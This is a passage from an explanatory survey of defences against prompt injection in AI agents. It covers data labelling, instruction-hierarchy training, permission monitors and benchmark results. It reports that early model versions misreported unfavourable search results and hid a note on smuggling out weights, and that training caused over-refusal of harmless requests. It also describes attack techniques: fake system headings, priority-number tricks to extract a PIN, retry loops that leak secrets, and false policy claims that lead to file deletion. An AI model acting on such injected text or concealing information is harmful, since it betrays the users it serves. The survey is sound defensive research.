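C₀ ~ₘ C₁  and  e₀ ~ₘ e₁  ⟹  ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ

where

- C₀ and C₁ are two conversations, and e₀ and e₁ are two programs with their data,
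- ~ₘ means "looks the same to an observer who can see only values whose labels *m* permits",
- pc records what has influenced the program's path so far,
- ⟦…⟧ₘ gives the probability of each outcome, as that observer sees it,
- ⌣ means that the two sets of probabilities are compatible: some third set, adding up to at most 1, is at least as large as both for every outcome.

Suppose two runs differ only in whether the inbox contains the plumber's invoice or the forger's, and an observer can't see anything marked U. The probabilities of the outcomes the observer sees may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or fail a check. If the program always finishes with the plumber's invoice, the theorem implies that the forged one can't make any of these outcomes more likely, and can make them less likely only by stopping some runs. If it stops a tenth of the runs, the probabilities of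 these outcomes fall by a total of 10 percentage points.

For the proof, the researchers define another way of running programs. It skips a computation and returns a blank value as soon as the computation's label goes beyond what the observer may see. This method never reads the invoice, so it gives the same probabilities for both runs. It also finishes at least as often as the real program, so its probabilities serve as the third set in the definition. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, and the theorems describe the program that actually calls the language model.

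The theorem holds even if an attacker controls every reply from the language model. It does require correct labels on the data sources, and it is useful only if the tools include checks. In one of the paper's examples, an email tool requires a trusted subject and body but accepts an untrusted recipient, so an injected message can change where the email goes but not what it says. The formal model also treats all data sources as part of the program. Garby and colleagues list this as a limitation because real tools interact with an outside world.

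### What a reviewer has to examine

LLMbda also allows endorsement through its `endorse` operation. Once a program uses it, the theorem guarantees only that secrets don't reach public outputs. The guarantee about untrusted influence no longer covers the endorsed value, so a reviewer has to decide whether each endorsement is justified.

Code that the model generates from untrusted text automatically runs under an untrusted label, and `endorse` can't raise a value above the label of the code that calls it. An attacker who gets `endorse` into generated code therefore gains nothing, unless an earlier endorsement has already removed the untrusted label from their text. Garby and colleagues sketch a stricter version that marks each endorsed value and prevents it from being endorsed again.

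They also sketch a version that endorses only values from a fixed list. A choice among *n* values carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so an email that selects one of Ana's 16 saved payees has at most 4 bits of influence. An arbitrary account number doesn't come from such a list, so this limit doesn't apply. For a task such as paying the bill in a named file, the researchers base the endorsement on the user's delegation, because she asked the agent to act on that file. Her delegation allows the agent to pay, but it doesn't establish that the account number in the file is correct, which is the question in Case A.

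Their tests support this. They built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and ran it on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in the data agents read. Only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to pay as a text file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Removing `endorse` blocked that attack, but it also blocked legitimate payments that depended on files.

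### Influence through branches

A program's branches can reveal secrets as well as let an attacker change protected data. Garby and colleagues show such a leak in CaMeL. In simplified form, a program sets a flag to true, changes it to false if the bank balance is low, and emails an outsider if the flag is still true. When the balance is high, the program never changes the flag, so the flag never receives the secret label and the email goes out. A system that labels only the steps a program runs will miss information revealed by a skipped step, in this case that the balance is high.

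LLMbda halts a program that tries to add to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. The halt can still reveal one bit of the secret. If software outside the labelling system keeps restarting the program, an attacker can extract the whole secret bit by bit. Garby and colleagues found such a retry loop around CaMeL. Randori retries inside LLMbda, on mock data, before it runs the final plan on the real account.

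Costa and colleagues exclude this kind of influence from their secrecy guarantee because, they argue, preventing it would come close to forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) instead presents NeuroTaint, a tool that examines records of finished runs for both copied text and influence on decisions. On the paper's own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. In Ana's case, such an audit would identify the forged invoice only after the money had gone.

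### When the email has to decide

Fixing the plan in advance works only if the user knows what needs doing. Costa and colleagues call a task *t* data independent if a single sequence of tool calls, ending in a reply, solves it for all data *d*. In symbols, ⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, where ⟦t⟧(d) is the set of sequences that work for *d*. Forwarding the three latest emails is data independent, but carrying out today's items on a to-do list is not, because the list determines which tools the agent needs.

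*Trident* grades requests by how much they leave to untrusted text. "Do what Jane's email says" leaves everything to the email, and *Trident* concedes that no policy can always separate the user's intention from an attacker's in that case. For requests that fix the sender, the subject or the account to pay from, *Trident* lets the planning model learn a limited amount from the email. A quarantined model answers questions that have a fixed set of possible answers, and each answer uses up part of a budget of β bits. Signals such as a refused tool call use up a second budget of σ bits. For a given request and given random choices, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action, or 16 if the budgets allow three yes-or-no answers and one refusal.

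One of those 16 could be the one the attacker wants, so *Trident* combines the budgets with limits on reach. In its example, a caterer's email asks for payment, and an injected line says the caterer's bank details have changed. The agent takes the account number from the company's own vendor records, so the email can only influence which of three known vendors the agent pays. No trusted record gives the amount, so only a cap limits it. The same arrangement would keep Ana's money out of the forger's account, though he could still cause an overpayment to the plumber.

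### Wrong labels at the source

Suppose Ana copies the forged invoice into the chat and types "please pay this". The forger's account number is now in a message from Ana, and most designs trust whatever the user sends. Willison warned that his pattern fails if someone tricks a user into pasting in untrusted text. *Trident* trusts the user's direct instructions, and Costa and colleagues label user messages trusted by default. LLMbda treats any unlabelled value as trusted and public, so a programmer who forgets to label untrusted data creates the same problem. The noninterference theorem still holds in all these cases, even though the forger receives the 240 euros.

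Costa and colleagues allow other labels on user messages, so an interface could mark pasted text as untrusted. It would then have to distinguish an invoice that Ana has checked from one she copied without checking.

A label can also mislead even when it gives the correct origin. *Trident* assumes that the mail server reports the sender correctly, but if a thief took over the plumber's mailbox, the server would correctly report the plumber's address on the thief's messages. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* advises against automatically trusting text even when its signature is verified, because a signature shows where the text came from, not whether it is safe or correct.

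### The cost of strict labels

An obvious objection to these rules is that they let an agent do very little. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how far labels spread when several agents share a task. They simulated thousands of random tasks, without a language model, and counted the share of tool calls that introduced or ran under a restrictive label. When four of the 20 calls in each task were sensitive, sending all messages through one central agent raised that share by about 5 percentage points over an ideal layout. Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them each reduced the spread, but no arrangement stopped it. These figures show how many calls a strict rule might block, not how many tasks would fail.

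In tests by Garby and colleagues with GPT-5.2 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 banking runs with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. Randori, whose checks are always on, completed 36, but it enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, and with 16 distinct tasks the margins of error are wide. A cleaner comparison is within Randori, where removing `endorse` reduced completed runs from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. Some of the work that the checks block can therefore be completed only if the agent may trust selected untrusted data.

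Another response is to pass on labels less cautiously. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a method that passes on a label only when the labelled text influenced the model's output. This method agrees with the strict one in over 85% of cases and leaves far fewer values needlessly restricted, but it gives up the strict method's guarantee, and attackers would look for the cases it gets wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests two research directions: removing or altering an input to measure its effect on the agent's actions, and studying the model's internal workings to trace influence directly.

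The objection is right about an agent that reads everything in one conversation, as Ana's blocked rent payment shows. It is weaker against designs that keep untrusted text in separate values. *Trident*'s benchmark has 45 tasks, most of which let untrusted text determine part of the plan. Under attack, the system completed 54% to 74% of the tasks, depending on the model, and no tested attack succeeded when a person could review its requests.

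## Experiments on training models to weigh text by its source

Because software can't track source labels through a language model, developers have also tried to train the model itself to weigh text by its source, using examples in which text from one source counts for more than text from another. No theorem guarantees that this works, so researchers test it by attacking the model and counting how often the attacks succeed.

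### Ranked instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that models were vulnerable to prompt injection largely because they gave strangers' text the same priority as the developer's. They ranked the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, then the model's own outputs, and last the tool outputs, such as web pages and emails. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

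Some lower-ranked instructions are legitimate. The developer of a car dealer's chatbot wouldn't object to a user asking it to speak Spanish, but would object to a user ordering it to sell a car for a dollar. Wallace and colleagues called the first kind of instruction aligned and the second misaligned, and built training examples for each.

For aligned instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. They trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen them. To produce injections for web pages, they trained a second model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the text it planted in search results confused the first model. They then trained the first model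 to give its original answer to the user's question. This version treated every instruction on a web page as misaligned.

The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a copy trained without the new examples. Resistance to attack improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack they had kept out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Describing the ranking in the system message worked much less well than training. But the trained model refused more harmless requests on two tests that used requests designed to resemble attacks.

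Unlike OpenAI's current Model Spec, the 2024 training made no exception for text whose instructions the user had asked the agent to follow. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, the company's training aims at the values in its constitution.

These ranks depend mostly on the channel through which text arrives. Messages from Ana's bank, her plumber and the forger all reach her assistant as tool outputs, so they all get the lowest rank. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks, but tool outputs share one of them. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that developers fix the role labels during training, so models learn fewer than five ranks, and it is unclear whether they could handle many more.

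The channel a message arrives through also doesn't determine whether it is an instruction. In an example from *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company, and the agent fetches an email. The email is either material to read or an implied request to share the details, depending on the rest of the conversation.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

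*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) makes a simpler distinction, between a prompt that the model should obey and data that it should only process. An application gives StruQ the two separately. Ordinary software joins them with reserved markers and repeatedly deletes any copies of those markers from the data until none remain. An attacker therefore can't insert a genuine marker to make the data look like a new prompt.

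The model then has to learn to respect the boundary. The researchers started with a standard training set, in which each example has a prompt, usually some data, and a good response. They left half the examples unchanged and, in the rest, added an instruction from another example to the data. Half of these additions also included imitation markers and a fake answer, as if the model had finished its first task and received a second. The target response always answered only the original prompt.

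The StruQ experiments used two models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, and planted an order to print "Hacked!" in 208 examples. The best handwritten attacks worked 96% of the time on the undefended models. StruQ cut the success rate of every handwritten attack to 2% or less, with almost no loss in the quality of answers. It was less effective against an attack that uses the model's internal calculations to search for an effective string of characters. That attack's success rate fell from 97% to 58% on Llama and from 99% to 56% on Mistral.

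Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, traced this weakness to the training target. StruQ makes the right answer more likely, but a model has so many possible responses that this barely lowers the probability of the wrong one. SecAlign therefore trains the model on both a preferred and a rejected answer. In one example, the prompt asks for a Python function, and the data contains a description of the function followed by "Do dinosaurs exist?" The preferred answer is the code, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. Software can build such examples without human judges because the answer to the planted question is already in the training set.

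Training minimises a standard measure from preference optimisation:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

where

- x is the input with the planted instruction,
- y₊ is the answer to the genuine prompt, and y₋ is the answer to the planted one,
- π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability before this training began,
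- σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1,
- β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly the measure responds to changes from the original model.

At the start of training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and L is log 2, about 0.69. L falls as the model comes to favour y₊ over y₋ by more than it originally did. On two models that companies had already trained to follow instructions, the strongest attacks succeeded 89% and 97% of the time without a defence, 27% and 45% with StruQ, and 1% and 8% with SecAlign. The training had used only simple planted instructions, so its effect carried over to attacks the models had never seen.

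### Measuring the separation

Egor Zverev and colleagues devised a test of how well a model keeps instructions and data apart, even when no attacker is involved. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a change to model architecture to improve this separation, describes the procedure. The test set has 9,160 pairs, each made up of an instruction and some data. For each pair, the tester inserts an unrelated instruction, called the probe, once in the instruction part and once in the data part, and compares the outputs. If the task is to summarise an article, for instance, the probe might ask for the capital of France. A model scores well if it answers the probe when it appears in the instruction part but not when it appears in the data part. A model that ignored all probes would score badly because it would be failing to follow instructions.

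The probes contain no attempts at persuasion, so the score measures what a model does by default. Even then, training doesn't fully prevent errors. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models often break the ranking. Its method finds the parts of a model where lower-ranked text outweighs higher-ranked text, then strengthens the influence of the higher-ranked text and weakens that of the lower-ranked text while the model runs. In tests with conflicting instructions on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, this raised the share of answers that obeyed the higher-ranked instruction from under 18% to as much as 92%, with no further training.

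### Attackers who know the defence

After SecAlign's results had suggested that a solution was close, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. These attacks repeatedly propose candidate texts, score how close each comes to succeeding, and revise the best. The researchers ran this loop using reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and the target model's gradients. They also held an attack competition with more than 500 people.

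Some of the defences target jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its safety rules, and the rest target prompt injection.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Highest reported success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO (jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
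| | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check on the model | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| | MELON | 95% |

Meta SecAlign is a larger, improved model built with SecAlign's method. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96% on the same benchmark. The 2% figure accurately measured how the model handled a fixed list of attacks, but it poorly predicts how the model will handle attacks written by someone who has seen the defence. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) also reports breaking defences of this kind, using attacks that exploit the model's architecture.

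Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, detailed feedback such as a detector's confidence score. A forger who sends Ana one email has neither advantage. But the human participants, some of whom had only limited information about the target, succeeded in every scenario. On a selected subset, they collectively had a 100% success rate, compared with 69% for the automated search. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the defences with one another, because the benchmarks differ.

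The attacks on StruQ often impersonated a system message. StruQ's software deletes the reserved markers, but an attacker can still write "System" as a heading in ordinary letters. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a training dataset for leading models, contains a more elaborate version of this attack. The attacker writes that any line beginning with a certain phrase and a priority number is a system instruction, then adds lines with priorities of 1000 and 1001 and orders the model to reveal a secret PIN.

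Training can even make this trick more effective. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that models learn to trust system and user text even from ordinary training data, because the replies in that data almost always follow such text. Explicit training strengthens this tendency. If faulty software then gives a stranger's text a privileged label, a well-trained model will give that text more influence. The model's ranking of sources therefore depends on other software labeling text correctly, much as the theorems about LLMbda do.

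### One attempt and a hundred

A single-attempt success rate understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. Gray Swan, a security company, tested Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 with attacks that had worked on several models in a public contest. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Anthropic describes the test in its system card for the model, which reports one set of results for injections hidden in outside data and another that also includes jailbreaks and attacks typed directly to the model.

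If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ, which is 38.2% for ten attempts and 99.2% for a hundred. The reported rates are lower, and far lower at a hundred attempts.

The most likely explanation is that some targets are harder to attack than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.46% chance of success against 63% of the targets, and that no attack in the test ever succeeds against the other 37%. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 4.7%, since 0.63 × 0.0746 = 0.047.

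| Attempts | Reported | Equal, independent chances | 63% of targets vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The fit is very good, but three numbers are too few to rule out a smoother spread of difficulty. Attempts that resemble one another would have a similar effect, because an attack that fails once will tend to fail again in a slightly different form. Either way, the 37% withstood a particular collection of attacks, and an attacker who learned from each failure might get further.

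Other models show the same pattern. In Willison's transcription of Anthropic's chart, the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro is 12.5% at one attempt, 60.7% at ten and 92.0% at a hundred. Independent attempts would give about 74% at ten and almost 100% at a hundred. For Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a computer through its screen, VentureBeat reports 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, when at least one independent attempt would almost certainly have succeeded. All 200 attempts against the same model failed in a restricted coding environment, so a rate measured on one kind of task shouldn't be applied to another.

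Conversely, a low average attack success rate does not guarantee a low risk for each user. According to Anthropic's 2026 card, one malicious email can go to a thousand inboxes. If the same model reads every copy in the same way, the attacks may succeed or fail together. A 0.1% average could then mean that most attack emails fail everywhere and a few work on many people.

That average comes from the same card, dated September 2026. A newer Gray Swan benchmark, which draws on competitions like the one Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed, has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked on various models. Attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within fifteen. Within fifteen attempts, the rate was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for the best model from another company. The attacks differ from those in the Opus 4.5 test, so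 the fall from 33.6% to 0.7% at ten attempts doesn't measure progress.

An attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the test scenarios succeeded far more often. In 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, it succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and at least once in 38 scenarios. On Opus 5 it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and at least once in all 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since real attackers rarely know the exact target and each attempt risks detection, but the results are still a useful corrective to the 1.0% figure.

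All the successful attacks behind the 56.87% figure came through an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that diverts requests it flags as cybersecurity risks to Opus 4.8, and in this test it diverted about 64% of requests. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests without a failure. This is encouraging, but the diverted requests may have contained the more dangerous attacks. Adding software that inspects tool results before the model acts on them lowered the overall rate to 12.80%, though the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

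### Refusing an order and believing a claim

All this training and testing concerns a source's authority to instruct the model, which has little to do with its credibility. In the main example in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won their basketball game. One web result contains an instruction to email the conversation to an attacker, and another lists a 121–105 win for the 76ers. The trained model ignores the instruction and reports the win, although both results have the lowest rank. The model would have had no more reason to doubt the second result if it had been false.

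In the training examples, the target is the answer the model would have given without the planted order. The model bases that answer on the rest of the web text, so it gets credit for repeating what the lowest-ranked source claims. SecAlign's formula likewise compares an answer to the genuine instruction with an answer to the planted one, and neither answer involves doubting the data. To teach doubt, the researchers would need examples with false claims and some way to know that they were false. Software can identify the genuine instruction by its position in the input, but it can't tell whose account a number belongs to by where the number appears.

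So a model could pass every test in this section and still pay Ana's forged invoice, believe the false news of her payment, or believe a false document that someone had planted in a company's files.

False claims can also get a model to do what it would refuse to do on command. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, one text that got past a detector and succeeded claimed that a new company policy required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. The user had asked for a calendar change, so a model that believed the claim would delete the file as part of the user's task. One of the texts that beat StruQ similarly claimed that the software receiving the answer expected a particular word at the start.

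Progress on refusing injected orders doesn't guarantee progress on weighing claims by their source. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 its most robust model on the Gray Swan benchmark, but in a separate audit, the same underlying model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

### What the training is good for

Training can influence decisions that permissions don't cover. A recruiter's software has to let the model score CVs, so a sandbox can't stop a candidate from raising their score with hidden instructions in their CV. A model trained to ignore instructions in data may still score the CV on its merits.

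This training also makes attacks harder. With an adaptive attacker in coding tasks and no safeguards outside the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 yielded to 17.7% of single attempts and to 70% of attackers who had 200 tries. Anthropic reports that the figures for Opus 4.5 were 0.3% and 10%. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training against injections, but it shows that a model's own behaviour can make a large difference. Greater resistance matters most against careless attackers, who reuse old tricks and soon move on. It is a weak reason to lift the limit on Ana's payments, because without the limit the forger gains more from each success.

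Stricter training can make the agent less useful. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* finds that many defences look effective because they suppress what the agent reads, and because most benchmarks state the whole task in the user's prompt. These defences do worse when the agent has to follow a configuration file or act on a condition it discovers during the task. The researchers tested eight defences, including several kinds besides training, and none combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed.

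A model that learns to disregard suspicious text may also fail to mention it. In simulated tests, early versions of Opus 4.5 misreported unfavourable search results about Anthropic's safety work, and didn't tell the user about a note explaining how to smuggle out the model's weights. Anthropic thinks both were side effects of its measures against prompt injection. The method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* carries a similar risk, because it trains the model to answer as though the planted text weren't there. An assistant that followed that pattern would ignore an order hidden in Ana's mail but wouldn't warn her about it.

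## Experiments on permission rules and data labels enforced outside the model

Training makes an agent less likely to obey a stranger, but it can't guarantee how the agent will respond to the next message. Many designers therefore also put ordinary software between the model and its tools. A reference monitor is a check outside the model that every action must pass before it takes effect. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites three requirements that James Anderson set for reference monitors in 1972: nothing can bypass the check, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify.

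A monitor also needs to check actions that have a clear meaning. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that rules about clicks and keystrokes make little sense for an agent that operates a web browser. One system they describe, ceLLMate, instead checks the web requests that the clicks produce. The problem is smaller when an agent uses tools with names and arguments, such as `send_money(recipient, amount)`. Progent, FIDES and PACE all assume such tools. Progent compares each call with permission rules, FIDES checks labels on the data behind the call, and PACE does both. Their developers tested all three on the same benchmark.

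### The AgentDojo benchmark

*AgentDojo* (2024) has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the benchmark as simulating an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging service Slack. A user might ask the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary, while the attacker wants it to send calendar entries to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where untrusted data would normally be, such as the body of an email.

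After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether money moved or a message went out, so no model has to judge the result. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, and utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes.

In many of the pairings of user task and attack, the attacker wants something the user never asked for, which favours permission rules. Costa and colleagues tested a simple defence called Tool Filter, in which a model reads the user's request before the agent starts work and removes the tools the task doesn't need. This reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20 without tracking where text came from.

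### Progent's permission rules

Controlling access only by removing whole tools is crude, because an agent that keeps its email tool to send one message can use it to send any message. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that also cover a tool's arguments. A rule might allow `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is a particular person. The monitor blocks any call that no rule allows, and rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it.

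In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Progent handles the request as follows:

1. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request alone. They allow only a search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes new rules that let the agent read mail and post to Slack.
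3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the Slack rule to that one recipient.
4. One of the recent emails contains an order to forward the inbox to an attacker, Eve. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the monitor blocks the call and the agent finishes the summary.

A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, checks every proposed change. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when

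A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. The agent's reach can therefore shrink on its own but grow only with approval, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the writer of the rules, Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Progent also lowered the rate for Meta SecAlign, a model already trained against injections, from 4.8% to 0.3%, so the two kinds of protection evidently caught different attacks.

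### When untrusted text helps write the rules

In the main tests, the software automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to simulate a careless user. The 1.0% attack rate therefore doesn't measure monotonic confinement, which guarantees nothing when the agent's reach grows whenever the model that writes the rules proposes it. That model has read the same tool results as the agent, so the low attack rate depends partly on the model's resistance to prompt injection, which permission rules are supposed to make unnecessary.

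When tool results can lead to wider permission rules, the limit on what an agent can reach depends on what a model believes. A stranger may then be able to extend the agent's reach by persuading a second model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this criticism of Progent, warning that hostile text in tool results may lead the update step to relax the rules.

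Progent has a partial safeguard. Before seeing the tool result, the model decides whether the rules need updating. But it reads the result before writing the new rules.

Progent's solver measures only the scope of a change, so it can't distinguish Alice's to-do list from Eve's order. Both arrive in emails, and both call for tools that the current rules don't allow. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the difference between an injection and a legitimate change of task depends on both the scope of the change and where the text came from.

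Shi and colleagues compared several ways of handling expansions of the permission rules. When they kept the first rules throughout, the attack success rate was 2.5%, so most of the fall from 39.9% came from rules the model wrote before it had read anything untrusted. Refusing every expansion while still accepting narrower rules gave the lowest attack rate of the automatic settings. Approving every expansion allowed slightly more attacks but let the agent complete more tasks than the fixed rules did.

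With a person reviewing the rules, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would seldom have to act. But the experiment assumed a reviewer who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject a malicious address. If Progent required Ana to approve the account number on the forged invoice, she would need another source to know it was wrong.

The researchers also attacked the update step directly, for example by planting instructions to allow the tools the attacker needed. This raised the attack success rate only marginally. The result is encouraging, but it is evidence about GPT-4o's behavior rather than the solver.

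### An independent test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which acted as the agent and wrote the rules. They used the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo suites and ran the whole study three times. In their adaptive attack, they described the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, hoping the model would add it to the rules.

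| Suite | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, Progent | Adaptive attacks, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Both columns for completed tasks come from runs under the standard attack. Progent clearly helped, but the adaptive result is weak evidence. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the adaptive attack's gentler wording, which was aimed at the rules, also made the agent less likely to follow the attacker's order. Each run also had only 40 attempts (eight Slack tasks with five attacks each), so the fall from 10.8% to 4.2% amounts to two or three fewer successes.

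The workspace suite cannot show whether Progent stops attacks, because no attack succeeded there even without a defence. In one trace the researchers inspected, the agent read a calendar entry containing an order to send away a security code, ignored the order and answered the user's question. The averages therefore rest on two suites, one model and one attack template. The researchers left out the travel suite because the small model got stuck in long loops, and they did not run an optimised search like the one Nasr and colleagues used against twelve other defences.

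The drop in completed tasks is much larger than in Progent's own tests, probably because a small model writes poor rules that block calls the task needs. The defended runs also made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### FIDES's labels on data

FIDES, the system from Costa and colleagues, gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When data is combined, FIDES combines the labels too. For example, if Ana, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

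FIDES builds on the dual-LLM pattern but hides less from the planning model. It works in four steps:

1. When a tool returns data, the software compares the data's labels with those of the conversation.
2. If adding the data would make the conversation's labels more restrictive, the software stores it as a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. Other data goes into the conversation as usual.
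3. The planning model can ask the quarantined model a question about the variable. It can require a fixed form of answer, such as yes or no. The label records that form, so a policy can accept one untrusted bit where it would refuse free text.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against that tool's policy. Consequential actions may require a trusted decision, and messages may require that every recipient is allowed to read the contents.

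Without the policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent. With the checks, no attacks succeeded. Averaged over the four suites, the ordinary agent using GPT-4o completed 84% of tasks without the checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 61%. Hiding data in variables recovers part of the task completion lost to strict labels, and recovers more with better models.

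AgentDojo doesn't mark which data is trustworthy, so Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. This meant that every attack was correctly labelled in advance. The zero result therefore shows that the software enforces correct labels, but not that a designer who hadn't seen the attacks would choose them.

In one run the researchers describe, a user had asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large amount, which had a trusted label, and changed the password without reading the untrusted description. An amount can't contain instructions, but a stranger who pays money into the account chooses the amount and can therefore influence what the agent does.

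With the policy used in these tests, FIDES could also pay Ana's forged invoice. For `send_money`, the software checked the label on the decision to call the tool but not the labels on the arguments, so the forger's account number would go through despite the untrusted label that would have revealed the fraud.

### PACE's argument against approving a tool in advance

Organisations often review a tool once and then let agents use it freely. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on this practice. Its example is a skill, a package of instructions and code that an agent loads when needed. The code sends an email whose body the model supplies. In one version, the instructions tell the model to fill in a fixed template, and in another they tell it to copy a password from the conversation. The code is identical, so a reviewer who examines only the code has to treat the two versions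 alike.

The theorem concerns one exit through which information can leave, such as the email tool. The exit is safe to within δ if, for every context *c* and every pair of possible secrets *s*₀ and *s*₁,

d(O(c, s₀), O(c, s₁)) ≤ δ

where

- O(c, s) gives the probability of each possible output through that exit when the secret is *s*,
- d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

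The bound means that an observer of the outgoing mail learns almost nothing about the secret. A review is sound if it never removes the runtime check from an exit that would then break this bound. Suppose that the evidence looks the same for a safe version and a leaking one, and that an attacker can produce a context in which the leaking version breaks the bound. By Theorem 1, a sound review must then keep the check for both, because the same evidence leads to the same decision, and removing the check would let the leaking version break the bound.

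The theorem therefore depends mostly on its assumption about evidence, and it doesn't apply to a reviewer who can tell the two versions apart. It is still a good argument against approving skills on their code alone, because the code determines what the skill can reach, but the instructions influence what the agent puts in the email.

### Two checks at each tool call

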